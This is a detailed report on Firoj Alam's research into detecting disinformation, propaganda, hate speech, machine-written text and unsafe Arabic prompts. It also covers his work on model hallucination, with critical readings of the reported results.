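# Firoj Alam on the misuse of generative AI for disinformation, propaganda and harmful content

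## Alam's work and why he and his co-authors see the Arab world as exposed

Firoj Alam is a computer scientist who builds and tests software for finding false, manipulative and hateful content online. He is a senior scientist at the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU) in Doha. According to HBKU's *Dr. Firoj Alam*, he earned his first degree at BRAC University in Bangladesh in 2007 and his doctorate at the University of Trento in Italy in 2016, and joined QCRI that year. The university credits him with more than 100 research papers. He currently studies subjects including disinformation, propaganda, fact-checking, AI-generated content and the testing of large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and can write, answer questions and classify text. Much of his work is on Arabic, and some is on Bangla and other languages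 for which researchers have few labelled examples. He also leads a project on critical digital literacy, which HBKU lists as running from 2023 to 2028.

People can use generative models to produce misleading text and images, and researchers can use them to detect such material. Alam's published work deals far more with detection.

### Misinformation, disinformation and propaganda

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person who spreads it. It includes rumours, conspiracy theories and satire that readers take as fact. Disinformation is false or misleading content spread deliberately to deceive or manipulate a chosen audience. For example, a seller who invents a cure and promotes it to frightened patients is spreading disinformation, while a man who believes the claim and forwards it to his relatives is spreading misinformation.

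Propaganda is communication designed to influence opinions or actions towards a specific goal through rhetorical and psychological devices, and it may be true or false. For example, if a town records four burglaries one year and eight the next, a candidate's poster might read, "Burglaries have doubled. Your family could be next." The figure is correct, so a fact-checker who tested only that would pass the poster. It is still propaganda, because it leaves out how small the numbers are and uses fear to win votes. Propaganda detection therefore looks for persuasion techniques, which are named devices, such as loaded language, that annotators mark in a text or meme.

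### What joint work can show about one author

Almost everything Alam has published on these subjects has several authors, so it is hard to tell what he himself thinks. His author page in the ACL Anthology, the open archive of computational linguistics, *Firoj Alam*, lists him as the 22nd of 34 authors on the 2026 overview of a contest on detecting online polarization in 22 languages. It also lists a few papers with a single co-author. In one of these, *Nexus at ArAIEval Shared Task*, Xiao and Alam (2023) wrote that disinformation and propaganda threaten societal harmony and undermine both informed decisions and trust in reliable sources, and that malicious actors exploit the vulnerabilities of audiences to shape public opinion. This is about as close as his papers come to a personal statement of concern, though it is the opening of a contest entry and does not describe generative models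 as a threat.

Contests of this kind, known as shared tasks, are a large part of his output. The organisers publish a dataset, teams build systems for it, and each system gets a score on the same measure. A shared task shows what its organisers think is worth measuring, but the results depend on what the teams built and are little evidence of how serious the organisers think the underlying threat is. The same is largely true of workshops. Alam was one of ten editors of the proceedings of a 2025 workshop on detecting AI-generated content, which is good evidence that he thinks the subject needs a research community, but not of any more specific view.

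Tutorials are a better guide to Alam's views, because presenters choose what to teach and in what order. At the Web Conference in April 2022, he taught one on fact-checking, "fake news" and propaganda with Preslav Nakov, then also at QCRI, and Giovanni Da San Martino of the University of Padova. The outline listed deepfakes and text generators such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 in the closing part, under future challenges. The presenters were treating generated content as a coming problem some months before ChatGPT was released.

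In March 2024 Alam, Chowdhury and colleagues gave a tutorial on LLMs themselves, *LLMs for Low Resource Languages in Multilingual, Multimodal and Dialectal Settings*, at the European computational linguistics conference EACL. They told their audience that the models remained limited in languages with little or moderate data because representative datasets were lacking. The schedule on their slides gave 70 minutes to models and their capabilities and 60 to prompting and benchmarking tools. The abstract focuses on whether the models work in these languages and does not mention misuse.

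Alam appears to have given no public interview on generative AI. Underline (2025), a site that hosts conference recordings, carries the talk on a Bangla hate speech contest that he organised with four colleagues, but a talk of that kind reports on the contest itself. As far as can be found, he has not said publicly how much he thinks generative AI adds to the problem of disinformation. He shares the positions below with named co-authors.

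### The argument about Arab vulnerability

Abouzied, Alam and colleagues (2025) set out the fullest of those shared positions in *Combating Misinformation in the Arab World*, a six-page article in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main international society for computing. They argue that misinformation is a global risk and that the Arab region is particularly vulnerable to it because of political instability, linguistic diversity and culture. The four researchers work at different institutions: Azza Abouzied at New York University Abu Dhabi, Alam at QCRI, Raian Ali at HBKU's College of Science and Engineering, and Paolo Papotti at EURECOM in France.

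Alam and his co-authors start their argument with language. Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is the formal written variety, but people in the region mostly talk and post in dialects, in English or French, or in mixtures of these. A detector has to handle all of them, and the same word can mean different things in different dialects. Alam and his co-authors give the example of a verb that a Tunisian pronounces *ynajjim* and an Egyptian *yenaggim*. It means "he can" in Tunisian Arabic but "he is practising astrology" in Egyptian Arabic, and Egyptians often use it to mock someone for making things up or claiming to know the unknowable. A system trained on Egyptian posts could therefore mistake a plain Tunisian remark about what a minister can do for an accusation of lying, and one trained on Tunisian posts could just as easily miss an Egyptian's accusation.

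The material varies by context and modality as well as dialect. A news article reads differently from a tweet, and the content may be text, an image, a meme or a video. Alam and his co-authors describe these as the axes of a space and invoke the "curse of dimensionality", in which the number of combinations multiplies with each axis and grows faster than the supply of labelled data. In a modest hypothetical case, five varieties of Arabic, three contexts and four modalities make 60 combinations. If researchers had 6,000 labelled items spread evenly, each combination would get 100, and those would still have to be divided among categories such as propaganda, hate speech and rumour. Real collections are far from even. ArPro, which Hasanain, Ahmad and Alam (2024) presented as the largest propaganda dataset to date, has about 8,000 paragraphs, all from newspaper articles.

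Abouzied and colleagues argue that labelling more data is difficult because it requires annotators who speak each dialect and guidelines that fit the annotators' own norms. A picture of women in revealing clothes may be considered offensive in some Arab cultures but not in others, so a single set of guidelines will not produce consistent labels. They also cite research in which AraBERT and MARBERT, language models built for Arabic, consistently outperform older machine-learning methods at detecting misinformation. Models of this type need a lot of data, so the shortage of labelled examples matters more than it used to.

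Alam and his co-authors also argue that authoritative information is scarce across the same range of languages and formats. In a crisis, people may search for something on which nobody credible has yet published, and whoever publishes first can fill the gap. Different communities in cities like Dubai and Doha follow different outlets, so there is no single source that everyone would check. Many people mistrust formal media and fact-checking organisations, the co-authors add, and rely instead on family, tribal or religious networks. They also say that media literacy is limited and that people have little motivation to correct others. Since automatic detection is also weak, false stories are less likely to be caught or corrected.

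The linguistic half of this argument is better supported than the social half. In a separate study, Bhatti and Alam (2026) translated multiple-choice questions from MSA into several dialects and found that LLMs did worse on the dialects. For the social half, Alam and his co-authors give no source for their statements about mistrust, tribal ties and media literacy, and no measure showing that the Arab world is more vulnerable than, say, South Asia or the Balkans. Some research they cite even counts against such a difference. It compared why Arab and British participants hesitate to correct misinformation and found that the misperceptions behind their reluctance were largely similar. Low trust in fact-checkers may well be a serious obstacle in Arab countries, but the article does not establish that this problem is distinctively Arab.

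Generative AI plays a small part in the article's argument. Language models appear mainly as defensive tools for classifying posts and labelling which search results push a false narrative and which counter it. The adversaries are people and organisations, such as state-sponsored actors and regional interest groups with money and channels of distribution. Alam and his co-authors' case that the Arab world is vulnerable does not depend on machines writing the falsehoods. They cite a paper on the machine generation of Arabic fake news, but only for its dataset. Easily generated text in any dialect could worsen several of the weaknesses they describe, most obviously the gaps in search results, but they do not make that argument in this article.

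The article has four authors, and its references give some indication of which parts reflect Alam's own research. The section on detection draws on several papers he co-wrote, including one on a dataset of Arabic propaganda memes and one testing whether GPT-4 can identify propaganda. The section on user correction relies on studies that Ali co-wrote. Alam is an author of the whole article, but the claims repeated in his other work are those about scarce data and dialects.

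They recur, for instance, in *The Landscape of Arabic Large Language Models*, which he co-wrote for the same special section of the magazine. The paper describes a shortage of digitised and labelled Arabic text, even though the language has more than 422 million native speakers. The shortage affects a model's initial training, its later training to follow instructions, and its alignment, the stage at which developers try to make its behaviour safe and acceptable. The paper mentions misinformation only briefly, as a benchmark topic and as something that could do harm if models used in schools or government made errors.

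### How far the argument carries over to Bangla

If the problem is scarce data and varied language, other languages should have it too. Bangla is a useful test because Alam has worked on it for years and its political and media setting is quite different from the Arab world's. *LLM-Based Multi-Task Bangla Hate Speech Detection* (Hasan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) introduced BanglaMultiHate, a dataset of YouTube comments labelled for the type, severity and target of the hate. Hate speech differs from misinformation because a comment can be hateful without making any factual claim, but detectors for both are difficult to build.

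In an October 2025 preprint, Hasan and colleagues describe collecting about 55,000 comments, mostly from the channel of the Bangla news broadcaster Somoy TV, and keeping 50,746 after removing duplicates and comments made up only of emojis or links. They also removed comments with Bangla written in the English alphabet. Thirty-five undergraduates, all native Bangla speakers, labelled the comments, with three people labelling each one. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.71 for type, 0.84 for severity and 0.79 for target.

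The researchers then compared several methods, including a support vector machine (SVM), an older technique that here used counts of short word sequences, and BanglaBERT, a comparatively small model trained on Bangla text. They also tested two LLMs, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, in versions with three and four billion parameters. They tried each LLM zero-shot (from instructions alone) and again after fine-tuning (further training on the labelled comments). The table gives the share of test comments that each method labelled correctly.

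| Method | Type of hate | Severity | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the commonest label | 0.564 | 0.660 | 0.597 |
| SVM | 0.609 | 0.672 | 0.629 |
| BanglaBERT, fine-tuned | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.715 |
| Llama 3.2, zero-shot | 0.275 | 0.508 | 0.340 |
| Qwen3, zero-shot | 0.520 | 0.589 | 0.434 |
| Llama 3.2, fine-tuned | 0.620 | 0.685 | 0.610 |
| Qwen3, fine-tuned | 0.595 | 0.661 | 0.598 |

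Given only instructions, both LLMs did worse than a rule that calls every comment harmless. Fine-tuning lifted them above that rule, though Qwen3 beat it only narrowly on severity and target. The 2026 version adds tests with a few examples in the prompt, and in its abstract the authors write that fine-tuned LLMs "rival" BanglaBERT. That is generous by the preprint's figures, which put the better LLM behind BanglaBERT by about nine points on type, four on severity and ten on target. The authors conclude that culturally grounded pretraining remains crucial, which matches the 2025 article's findings on models built for Arabic.

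The comparison somewhat favoured BanglaBERT, however. The team trained it separately for each task and kept the best of ten runs, while the LLMs had to handle all three tasks at once, with no comparable selection among runs. More importantly, the LLMs had only three or four billion parameters, which is tiny by the standards of late 2026. The experiment shows that small general-purpose models handle Bangla badly without extra training, but it cannot show that the strongest current models do.

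The argument that data is scarce is stronger, because it does not depend on the choice of model. BanglaMultiHate is among the largest manually labelled collections of its kind, but it has only 170 comments labelled as sexist, about one in 300, and only 29 of those are in the test set. That is too few to train a detector well or to test it reliably. The collection also covers only one modality, one platform and one way of writing the language. A team that wanted to add regional dialects, memes or Bangla in Latin letters would face the same multiplying need for labelled data that Abouzied and colleagues describe for Arabic.

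Signs of the pattern appear well beyond these two languages. Naseem and colleagues (2026), a large group that includes Alam, tested models on more than 110,000 items in 22 languages and found that most could detect whether a post was polarizing but were substantially worse at identifying in what way. The quantity of data probably doesn't fully explain the pattern, though. Laskar, Alam and colleagues (2026) ran a contest that year for systems translating between Arabic and five other languages. The winning systems for Bangla scored lowest in both directions, even though the Bangla training set was about as large as the others.

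Comments under a broadcaster's videos can't support the social half of the argument, because they don't show whether Bangla speakers trust fact-checkers, where they turn for news in a crisis, or how often a Bangla search returns nothing reliable. Researchers would have to study those questions in Bangladesh and West Bengal before extending the article's claim of special vulnerability to either place.

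## Generated text, harmful prompts and false answers

Some of Alam's other work deals directly with generative models, which the argument about Arab vulnerability barely touches on. It covers people using the models to write deceptive content, people asking them for help with something harmful, and the models giving false answers that nobody wanted. This report uses these three categories only to sort projects that he carried out with different co-authors and for different reasons. His papers do not divide the work this way.

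### Detecting machine-written text

The most explicit reference to generated disinformation in Alam's record is in an undated call for student interns, HBKU's *Towards the Robustness of Generative AI*. It lists Alam and Maram Hasanain as mentors of a project called "Identifying Generated Disinformation and Persuasion Technique", in which two or three students would build detection models for Arabic and English and deploy them for use by other software. Apart from the title, the project description covers disinformation in digital media generally and does not discuss what generative models add.

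The workshop on detecting AI-generated content, held in Abu Dhabi in January 2025, was a much larger undertaking. *Firoj Alam* lists him first among the editors of its proceedings. He also helped organise two of its contests, one on text from many sources and one on student essays.

In the first of these, *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked whether a single detector could recognise the output of many models across many kinds of text. Alam is the third of the six authors. The team wanted such detectors to help combat misinformation, phishing and other fraud, and cited research finding that people struggle to spot generated text and that it is often more persuasive than human writing.

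The contest used a dataset called RAID, which includes up to about 2,000 human-written documents in each of eight domains: scientific abstracts, books, news, poetry, recipes, Reddit posts, reviews and Wikipedia articles. Eleven models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, wrote a counterpart to each document. For a second part of the contest, the organisers added versions altered to mislead detectors, for example by misspelling words or paraphrasing. The teams knew every domain, model and type of alteration in advance, so only the documents in the test set were new.

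Nine teams submitted 23 detectors. The organisers adjusted each detector, separately in each domain, until it wrongly flagged 5% of the human-written texts (a 5% false positive rate), then measured how much of the generated text it caught. The Leidos team caught 99.4% and the Pangram team 99.3%, and each caught 97.7% of the altered texts. The abstract calls these results "accuracies of over 99%", but that figure leaves out the errors on human writing. The other seven teams caught less than 99%, some of them far less.

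Part of the success may come from quirks in the data. Dugan and colleagues found that every generated recipe had numbered steps and no human-written one did, so a detector could do well on recipes by looking for them. When they removed the most obvious clues of this kind and retrained a standard detector, its score fell from 92.67 to 89.67. They did not have enough evidence to say whether such clues explain the top scores.

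The essay contest had a different motive, which was concern about cheating and the quality of education. It ran from September to November 2024, and its web page, CodaLab's *AI vs. Human* (2024), lists Alam's account as the organiser. In their workshop slides, *GenAI Content Detection Task 2*, Chowdhury, Almerekhi and colleagues (2025) argued that over-dependence on generative AI hinders critical thinking and learning and can lead to dishonesty. They wrote that "we urgently need solutions" for detecting generated content, which is stronger language than Alam and his co-authors use about generated disinformation.

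Twenty-five teams submitted systems for English and 21 for Arabic. The best systems had F1 scores above 0.98 in both languages. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses generated essays or flags human ones. Labelled data is scarce in Arabic, but the result suggests that this matters less when a model can generate half of the examples, though essays are formal and provide little evidence about dialect.

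### What a 5% false positive rate means in use

A detector's usefulness depends on how common generated text is in the material it checks. Suppose a platform has 100,000 posts, 1% of them generated, and runs a detector as good as the contest winners. The detector catches 990 of the 1,000 generated posts. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000 posts that people wrote, or 4,950 posts. Only one in six of the 5,940 posts it flags is generated.

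If half of the posts were generated, the same detector would flag 49,500 of them and 2,500 human ones, so about 95% of its flags would be correct. If 1% were generated, the platform would need a false positive rate of about 0.11%, roughly 1/45 of the contest's 5%, for 90% of its flags to be correct. The organisers chose 5% as a fixed point for comparing detectors, not as a recommendation for moderators. A platform could set a stricter threshold and accept that it would miss more generated text.

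Correctly flagging a post as machine-generated would not show that it is misleading. Someone may have used a model to translate an accurate account of a flood, and a detector of generated text would not flag a lie that a person wrote. The contests therefore test one possible part of a defence against disinformation, and a moderator would still have to judge the content.

### Unfamiliar genres, models and prompts

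Dugan and colleagues warn that success on known models and domains does not imply success on new ones. They defend the design by arguing that most of the text a commercial detector sees will come from a few popular models and a few high-risk domains, so a detector that works well on those is worth having. That argument is reasonable for essays, where a teacher knows the genre, but weaker for disinformation, because the people producing it can choose their model and have a reason to pick one that detectors handle badly.

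*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, had already given evidence of this weakness. It tested 12 detectors and found that they were easily fooled by generative models they had not seen before and by changes in how a model selected its words. Alam was not an author of that paper.

For Arabic, the best test of detectors on unfamiliar material comes from *ALHD*, by Khairallah and Zubiaga (2025) of Queen Mary University of London. They collected human-written news, social media posts and reviews, and had three models write new texts on the same topics, in the same dialects and at similar lengths. The resulting dataset has 405,456 texts. They trained ten detectors from the BERT family, which includes AraBERT, and tested them on an equal mix of human and generated text, where guessing would be right half the time.

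When the training data included all three genres, these detectors averaged 97.3% accuracy. When Khairallah and Zubiaga left news out of training and tested on it, the average fell to 61.7%, and the best detector reached about 77%. When they held back one collection of tweets but kept another in training, average accuracy was 98.9%, so an unfamiliar source alone does not explain the drop. They suggest that generated news resembles human news in style, and that differences in length and dialect also play a part. The failure on news matters because fabricated stories often imitate news reports.

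ALHD leaves tests on unfamiliar models to future work, and it used ordinary, cooperative prompts. *Stylometry Analysis of Human and Machine Text for Academic Integrity* (2026) compared academic texts generated with two prompts and found that detection became significantly worse when the prompt changed. So the 99% in the RAID contest and the 0.98 in the essay contest are best read as results for familiar conditions.

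Human readers do not reliably recognise generated text either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes an experiment in which 63 university lecturers read excerpts in the style of German academic theses. They correctly identified 57% of the generated texts and 64% of the human-written ones. The automatic detectors in that experiment also did only slightly better than chance, far below the contest results on essays.

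### Generated propaganda in the field

In *Generative Propaganda*, Cuevas, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used interviews to study how people influence opinion with generative models, which none of these tests shows. They spoke to defenders, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials, in Taiwan, and to both defenders and the influencers, political consultants and advertisers who make the material in India.

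Cuevas and colleagues found that deception was not the main reason for using AI. The Indian creators wanted to persuade, and they often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks. The Taiwanese defenders saw deception as part of a wider effort to make certain narratives look more common online than they were. Cuevas and colleagues also argue that the word "deepfake" has too much influence on what defenders expect and which countermeasures they prioritize.

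This fits the distinction between disinformation and propaganda better than it fits the idea of a detection contest. If a political video is openly artificial, a detector can only confirm what viewers already know, and it is more useful to ask which persuasion techniques the video uses. But the interviews do not show that worries about scale are unfounded. AI saved the creators effort in moving messages between languages and media, and it helped them evade detection by people and algorithms. Easier translation could matter a great deal in the Arab world, which has many varieties of language, but evidence from Taiwan and India cannot show whether anyone is using it there.

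Reports from the Gulf in 2026 offer examples but no measurements. Gulf Times covered an online panel, which did not include Alam, on media coverage of the Iran war. Taleb al-Atbah of Qatar University cited AI-generated videos of Iranian weapons and fabricated clips of politicians. He warned that such clips could shape opinion in wartime, when people are anxious and want information, but added that generative AI was not as dominant as people often portray it. Walid al-Saqaf of the Doha Institute for Graduate Studies said that deepfake technology was pulling further ahead of verification tools.

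Officials in Qatar are worried too. At the end of November, the country's National Cybersecurity Agency held a workshop on what deepfakes and disinformation mean for newsrooms, according to The Peninsula's *Qatar strengthens media readiness to counter AI-driven disinformation* (2026). People in the Gulf mostly cite examples involving pictures and video, but both contests Alam helped organise dealt with text, so even a perfect entry in either would have missed a fabricated video of a politician.

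### Screening harmful prompts in Arabic

A filter can also check a user's prompt before a model answers it. Alam is the first author of the overview of ArGuard, a 2026 shared task with one track on hateful memes and another on prompts. Alam, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUARD SHARED TASK*, asked teams to classify Arabic prompts as safe or unsafe, and then to assign prompts to one of seven types of harm.

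A prompt counts as unsafe if it expresses harmful intent, openly or by implication. A prompt that mentions a painful subject can still be safe. In one of the organisers' examples, someone who was touched on a crowded bus asks whether that was harassment. A filter that reacted to the word "harassment" would block this request for help. In another example, someone wants to threaten a colleague anonymously, and the organisers label the prompt as unsafe and as bullying.

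The safe-or-unsafe task used 27,047 prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and five dialects: Algerian, Egyptian, Moroccan, Palestinian and Syrian. The best macro-F1 score, which weights rare and common classes equally, was 0.984. For the seven types of harm, the best score was 0.790, compared with 0.687 for the organisers' simple system.

Two teams scored 0.984, but the next scored 0.924, and 15 of the 22 entries scored 0.755 or lower. The low scores are probably due in part to differences between the training and test data. About 80% of the training prompts were unsafe, compared with 49% of the test prompts, so a system trained to expect mostly unsafe prompts would flag too many harmless ones. The organisers also took all the training prompts from one collection, ArabicDialectSafety, and added prompts from a second, AraSafe, only for the test.

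Khairallah and Zubiaga, who created ALHD, made up one of the two winning teams. They noticed that the training data had few safe prompts in MSA and added some from AraSafe. This was sensible, but it trained their system on the kind of material that the organisers had otherwise kept for the test. Their score is therefore weaker evidence of how a filter would handle prompts from an entirely new source. Everyday use would probably differ again, since most people who write to a chatbot presumably want nothing harmful.

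The published counts also conflict. Alam and colleagues write that AraSafe supplied 4,810 safe prompts to the test, but they list only 3,958 safe prompts in the whole test set for the safe-or-unsafe task. Either one of the figures is wrong or the description leaves out a step.

The organisers also had to convert AraSafe's categories of harm, turning "Illegal Activities" into bullying, "Explicit Content" into harassment and "Other Harmful Content" into self-harm. A system could therefore classify a prompt sensibly and still lose marks. The organisers acknowledge that some of the conversions were inexact, say that this affected a small number of test items, and told the teams after the contest. Some of the gap between 0.790 and a perfect score may be due more to the labels than to the systems.

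The seven types are self-harm, harm to others, harassment, fraud and deception, bullying, hate speech, and adult content, and none of them covers disinformation. AraSafe had a "Misinformation" category, but the organisers merged it and "Privacy Violation" into "Fraud and Deception", and the two contributed only 185 prompts in total. ArGuard's results therefore cannot show how well a filter would recognise a request to write a false news report, although recognising such requests is how work on harmful prompts could most directly help against generated disinformation.

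The organisers write that a system trained on the data may miss harmful content or flag harmless content, and they recommend that people oversee it rather than leave decisions to it. They put the memes online for non-commercial research and released the prompts through a controlled-access process.

### False answers about pictures and religion

Models can also mislead people who ask honest questions by giving false or unsupported answers, which researchers call hallucinations. These answers can count as misinformation even though nobody meant to deceive.

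*Once Correct, Still Wrong* (Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues, 2026), by a team of five at QCRI that includes Alam, studies hallucination in vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input. Its dataset, M2CQA, has 9,990 items based on images from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Each item pairs an image with one true statement and two that are false but culturally plausible. For a picture of a khanjar, a traditional curved dagger, the false statements are that it is a ceremonial sword for dances and that it is a hunting knife. The model classifies each statement separately as true or false.

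A model that says "true" to everything would get every true statement right. Mousi and colleagues therefore look only at the images for which the model accepted the true statement, and ask how often it then accepted at least one of the false ones. They call this the counterfactual hallucination rate (CFHR):

CFHR = (share of items with the true statement right − share with all three statements right) ÷ share with the true statement right

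Suppose a model accepts the true statement for 930 of 1,000 images, and for 651 of those it also rejects both false statements. It fails on the other 279, so its rate is 279 ÷ 930, or 0.30, which is the rate Google's Gemma-3-27B had in MSA. The table gives the results when the researchers asked for a plain "true" or "false". "True" is the share of true statements the model accepted, and the dialect figures are averages for Egyptian and Levantine Arabic.

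| Model | English: true | English: CFHR | MSA: true | MSA: CFHR | Dialects: true | Dialects: CFHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| Fanar-Oryx | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| AIN | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

Every model did worst in the dialects, but the size of the change varied greatly. AIN, a model with extra training on Arabic, went from 0.14 in English to 0.79 in dialect because it accepted most of what it read, including 62% of the false statements. For the other three, most of the increase came between English and MSA, and dialect added only another 0.01 to 0.03. The abstract's description of a sharp rise, especially in dialects, fits AIN much better than the other models.

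Mousi and colleagues warn against reading the CFHR alone, because a model with a low rate may also reject many true statements. Fanar-Oryx, which comes from QCRI's own Fanar project, seems almost as steady as Qwen3-VL by this measure, but it rejected 29% of the true statements in dialect. Multiplying the share of true statements a model accepted by one minus its CFHR gives the share of images for which it judged all three statements correctly. That share fell from about 83% in English to 60% in dialect for Fanar-Oryx, and from about 84% to 73% for Qwen3-VL.

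They also varied the instructions. When a model had to answer first and then justify its answer, its hallucination rate usually fell. When it had to reason first, the rate often rose. For Fanar-Oryx in dialect, it rose from 0.15 with a plain answer to 0.39. The researchers suggest that reasoning first can bring in background knowledge that the question did not call for. In one case, Qwen3-VL identified star anise in a picture of biryani but rejected the true statement on the grounds that the spice was not typical of Middle Eastern cooking. The abstract says that reasoning first "consistently" increases hallucination, but Gemma-3-27B did better with it in all three language settings.

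GPT-4.1 wrote the statements and translated them into the dialects, so some errors may come from unnatural wording. People checked only 15% of the dataset. The models tested were open-weight, with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger models generally had lower rates, so the figures are a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026. The comparison between languages is more useful, because each model was tested on the same pictures in every language.

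Alam has also worked on false answers to religious questions. Bhatia, Alam and colleagues (2026) write that unsupported answers about Islam may have serious religious consequences. They built IslamicFaithQA, a set of 3,810 questions in Arabic and English, to measure how often a model invents an answer and whether it declines when it lacks evidence. Models answered better when they could look up passages of the Qur'an, and better still when they could search repeatedly and revise their answers.

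Abbas, Alam and colleagues (2026) describe a related system already in public use, Fanar-Sadiq, which sends each question about Islam to a suitable tool. One tool looks up the exact text of a verse and checks quotations against it, while others use fixed rules to calculate inheritance shares or zakat, the obligatory charitable payment. People accessed the system more than 1.9 million times in less than a year. Its developers report strong results on public benchmarks, but these do not measure how often those users received a false answer.

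## Detecting propaganda and hate in Arabic text and memes

Most of Alam's work on detection is about how texts and images are used to influence people, regardless of whether a person or a model produced them. A propaganda detector can work at three levels of detail. Take the invented sentence "Only a traitor would oppose the new port, which opens in May." The detector can first classify the sentence as propaganda or not. It can then identify the techniques, which here are name-calling and a false dilemma, since the sentence presents support and treason as the only options. Finally, it can mark the words that contain each technique, which are "traitor" for the name-calling and everything before the comma for the false dilemma.

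Marked spans are the most useful output for readers, who can judge the words for themselves. They are also the hardest for both people and models to get right.

### ArPro and the tests of GPT-4

In *Can GPT-4 Identify Propaganda?*, Hasanain, Ahmad and Alam (2024) studied all three questions with ArPro, their collection of 8,000 paragraphs from 2,810 articles on 300 Arabic news sites. Three annotators read each paragraph separately and marked any of 23 propaganda techniques. Two consolidators with more experience then reviewed the marks together, settled disagreements and added techniques the annotators had missed.

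About 63% of the paragraphs contained at least one propaganda technique. The researchers deliberately included articles about disputed claims, where they expected more propaganda, so this figure is not an estimate for Arabic news generally. Loaded language made up 59% of the marked spans (10,388 of 17,521), while the straw man, which misrepresents an opponent's position, appeared 25 times.

The researchers fine-tuned two smaller models, AraBERT and the multilingual XLM-RoBERTa, on about 6,000 of the paragraphs and compared them with a 2023 version of GPT-4 given only instructions. Each cell in the table gives micro-F1, then macro-F1. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, so common techniques affect it more than they affect macro-F1.

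| Question | Random guessing | Best fine-tuned model | GPT-4, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it propaganda? | 0.510 / 0.503 | 0.767 / 0.750 | 0.526 / 0.510 |
| Which of six broad groups of techniques? | 0.215 / 0.161 | 0.656 / 0.321 | 0.540 / 0.341 |
| Which of the 23 techniques? | 0.078 / 0.055 | 0.608 / 0.128 | 0.372 / 0.156 |
| Which words? | 0.010 / 0.010 | 0.387 / not reported | 0.117 / 0.102 |

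The 0.387 comes from *Large Language Models for Propaganda Span Annotation* (2024), a companion paper by the same three researchers.

GPT-4's micro-F1 was much lower for techniques and spans than for the broader questions, but it was already far behind the smaller, fine-tuned models on the simplest question, whether a paragraph contained propaganda. It scored 0.526 on that question and 0.592 after seeing three examples, while labelling every test paragraph as propaganda would have scored 0.627. GPT-4 had the higher macro-F1 on the two middle questions, so the paper's statement that fine-tuned models "consistently outperform" it is true only of micro-F1. The fine-tuned models learned the common techniques well and the rare ones badly, probably because the training data had so few examples of the rare ones, including only 19 of straw man.

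GPT-4 also struggled to find spans in European languages. It scored 0.111 on English, slightly below its 0.117 on Arabic, and between 0.057 and 0.138 on five other European languages, although the datasets differ. Some of its low scores came from position errors, because it often quoted the right words but gave the wrong position for them in the paragraph. Correcting the positions in the companion study raised its score on the training paragraphs from 0.050 to 0.117.

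These results are now mostly of historical interest. The newest general-purpose model with a published score on this task appears to be GPT-4o, which the same group tested in 2025 on a closely matching set of Arabic paragraphs. It scored a macro-F1 of 0.567 on the yes-or-no question, between GPT-4's scores with and without examples. The much stronger models of late 2026 may do better, but they would still have to learn what the annotators counted as propaganda. In ArPro, a single loaded word can make a paragraph propagandistic, and a short instruction does not convey that standard well.

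### Using GPT-4 to review human labels

The companion paper tested whether GPT-4 could make labelling cheaper in three roles. As an annotator, it received only the paragraph and the list of techniques. As a selector, it also received the techniques that the three human annotators had named. As a consolidator, it also received the exact words they had marked, and chose which marks to keep. The researchers then trained AraBERT on the labels from each role and tested it on new paragraphs.

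| Source of the labels | Match with expert labels (micro-F1) | AraBERT trained on them (micro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as annotator | 0.117 | 0.127 |
| GPT-4 as selector | 0.297 | 0.236 |
| GPT-4 as consolidator | 0.670 | 0.335 |
| Human consolidators | – | 0.387 |

Consolidating is much easier than annotating, because most of the answers are already on the list. The human consolidators could also change a span or add a new one, which GPT-4 was not asked to do. Hasanain and colleagues do not report how a simple rule, such as keeping what two of the three annotators marked, would have scored. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.670 is due to GPT-4's judgement and how much to the annotators' work.

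The result is still useful in practice. Replacing the consolidators with GPT-4 lowered AraBERT's score by about 13% on ArPro and by about 18% on test data from a separate 2024 contest. The lower contest score, 0.334 instead of 0.406, still beat the winner's 0.300. A team could therefore keep the three ordinary annotators for each paragraph and do without the two experts. That would help where experts are expensive, but not with a dialect for which a team has no annotators, because the labels GPT-4 produced alone were nearly worthless for training.

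Other researchers have divided the work between models and people differently. *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025) has a model mark and explain the spans before people verify them. This could save more work, but people who start from a model's suggestions may overlook spans the model missed. In *Council of LLMs*, Sharma, Jain and colleagues tested models alone and alongside people, and noted that researchers often question using models alone on subjective matters.

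The companion paper also contains a rare direct warning about generative misuse. Hasanain and colleagues planned to release their annotations, and cautioned that someone could use them to generate similar content. Examples of name-calling labeled to train a detector, for instance, could also help a text generator produce it.

### Adding explanations to the labels

A propaganda label alone gives readers little reason to trust it and doesn't explain the technique. In *PropXplain*, Hasanain, Hasan and colleagues (2025) added written explanations to 21,097 Arabic news paragraphs and tweets and 6,015 English items. They hoped the explanations would improve media literacy and help people judge when to trust a detector.

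OpenAI's o1 model wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it each text with the label people had already chosen and asked it to explain in under 100 words why the label was right. Three people then rated every explanation in the test sets from 1 to 5 for clarity, plausibility, informativeness and faithfulness. The average ratings were between 4.26 and 4.49 in Arabic and above 4.7 in English.

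The explanations did not make detection more accurate overall. The team fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to give both a label and an explanation, and its macro-F1 in Arabic was 0.760, compared with 0.780 for the same model trained on labels alone. In English, macro-F1 was 0.675 with explanations and 0.686 without, although micro-F1 was slightly higher with them. The small loss may be acceptable if the explanations help readers.

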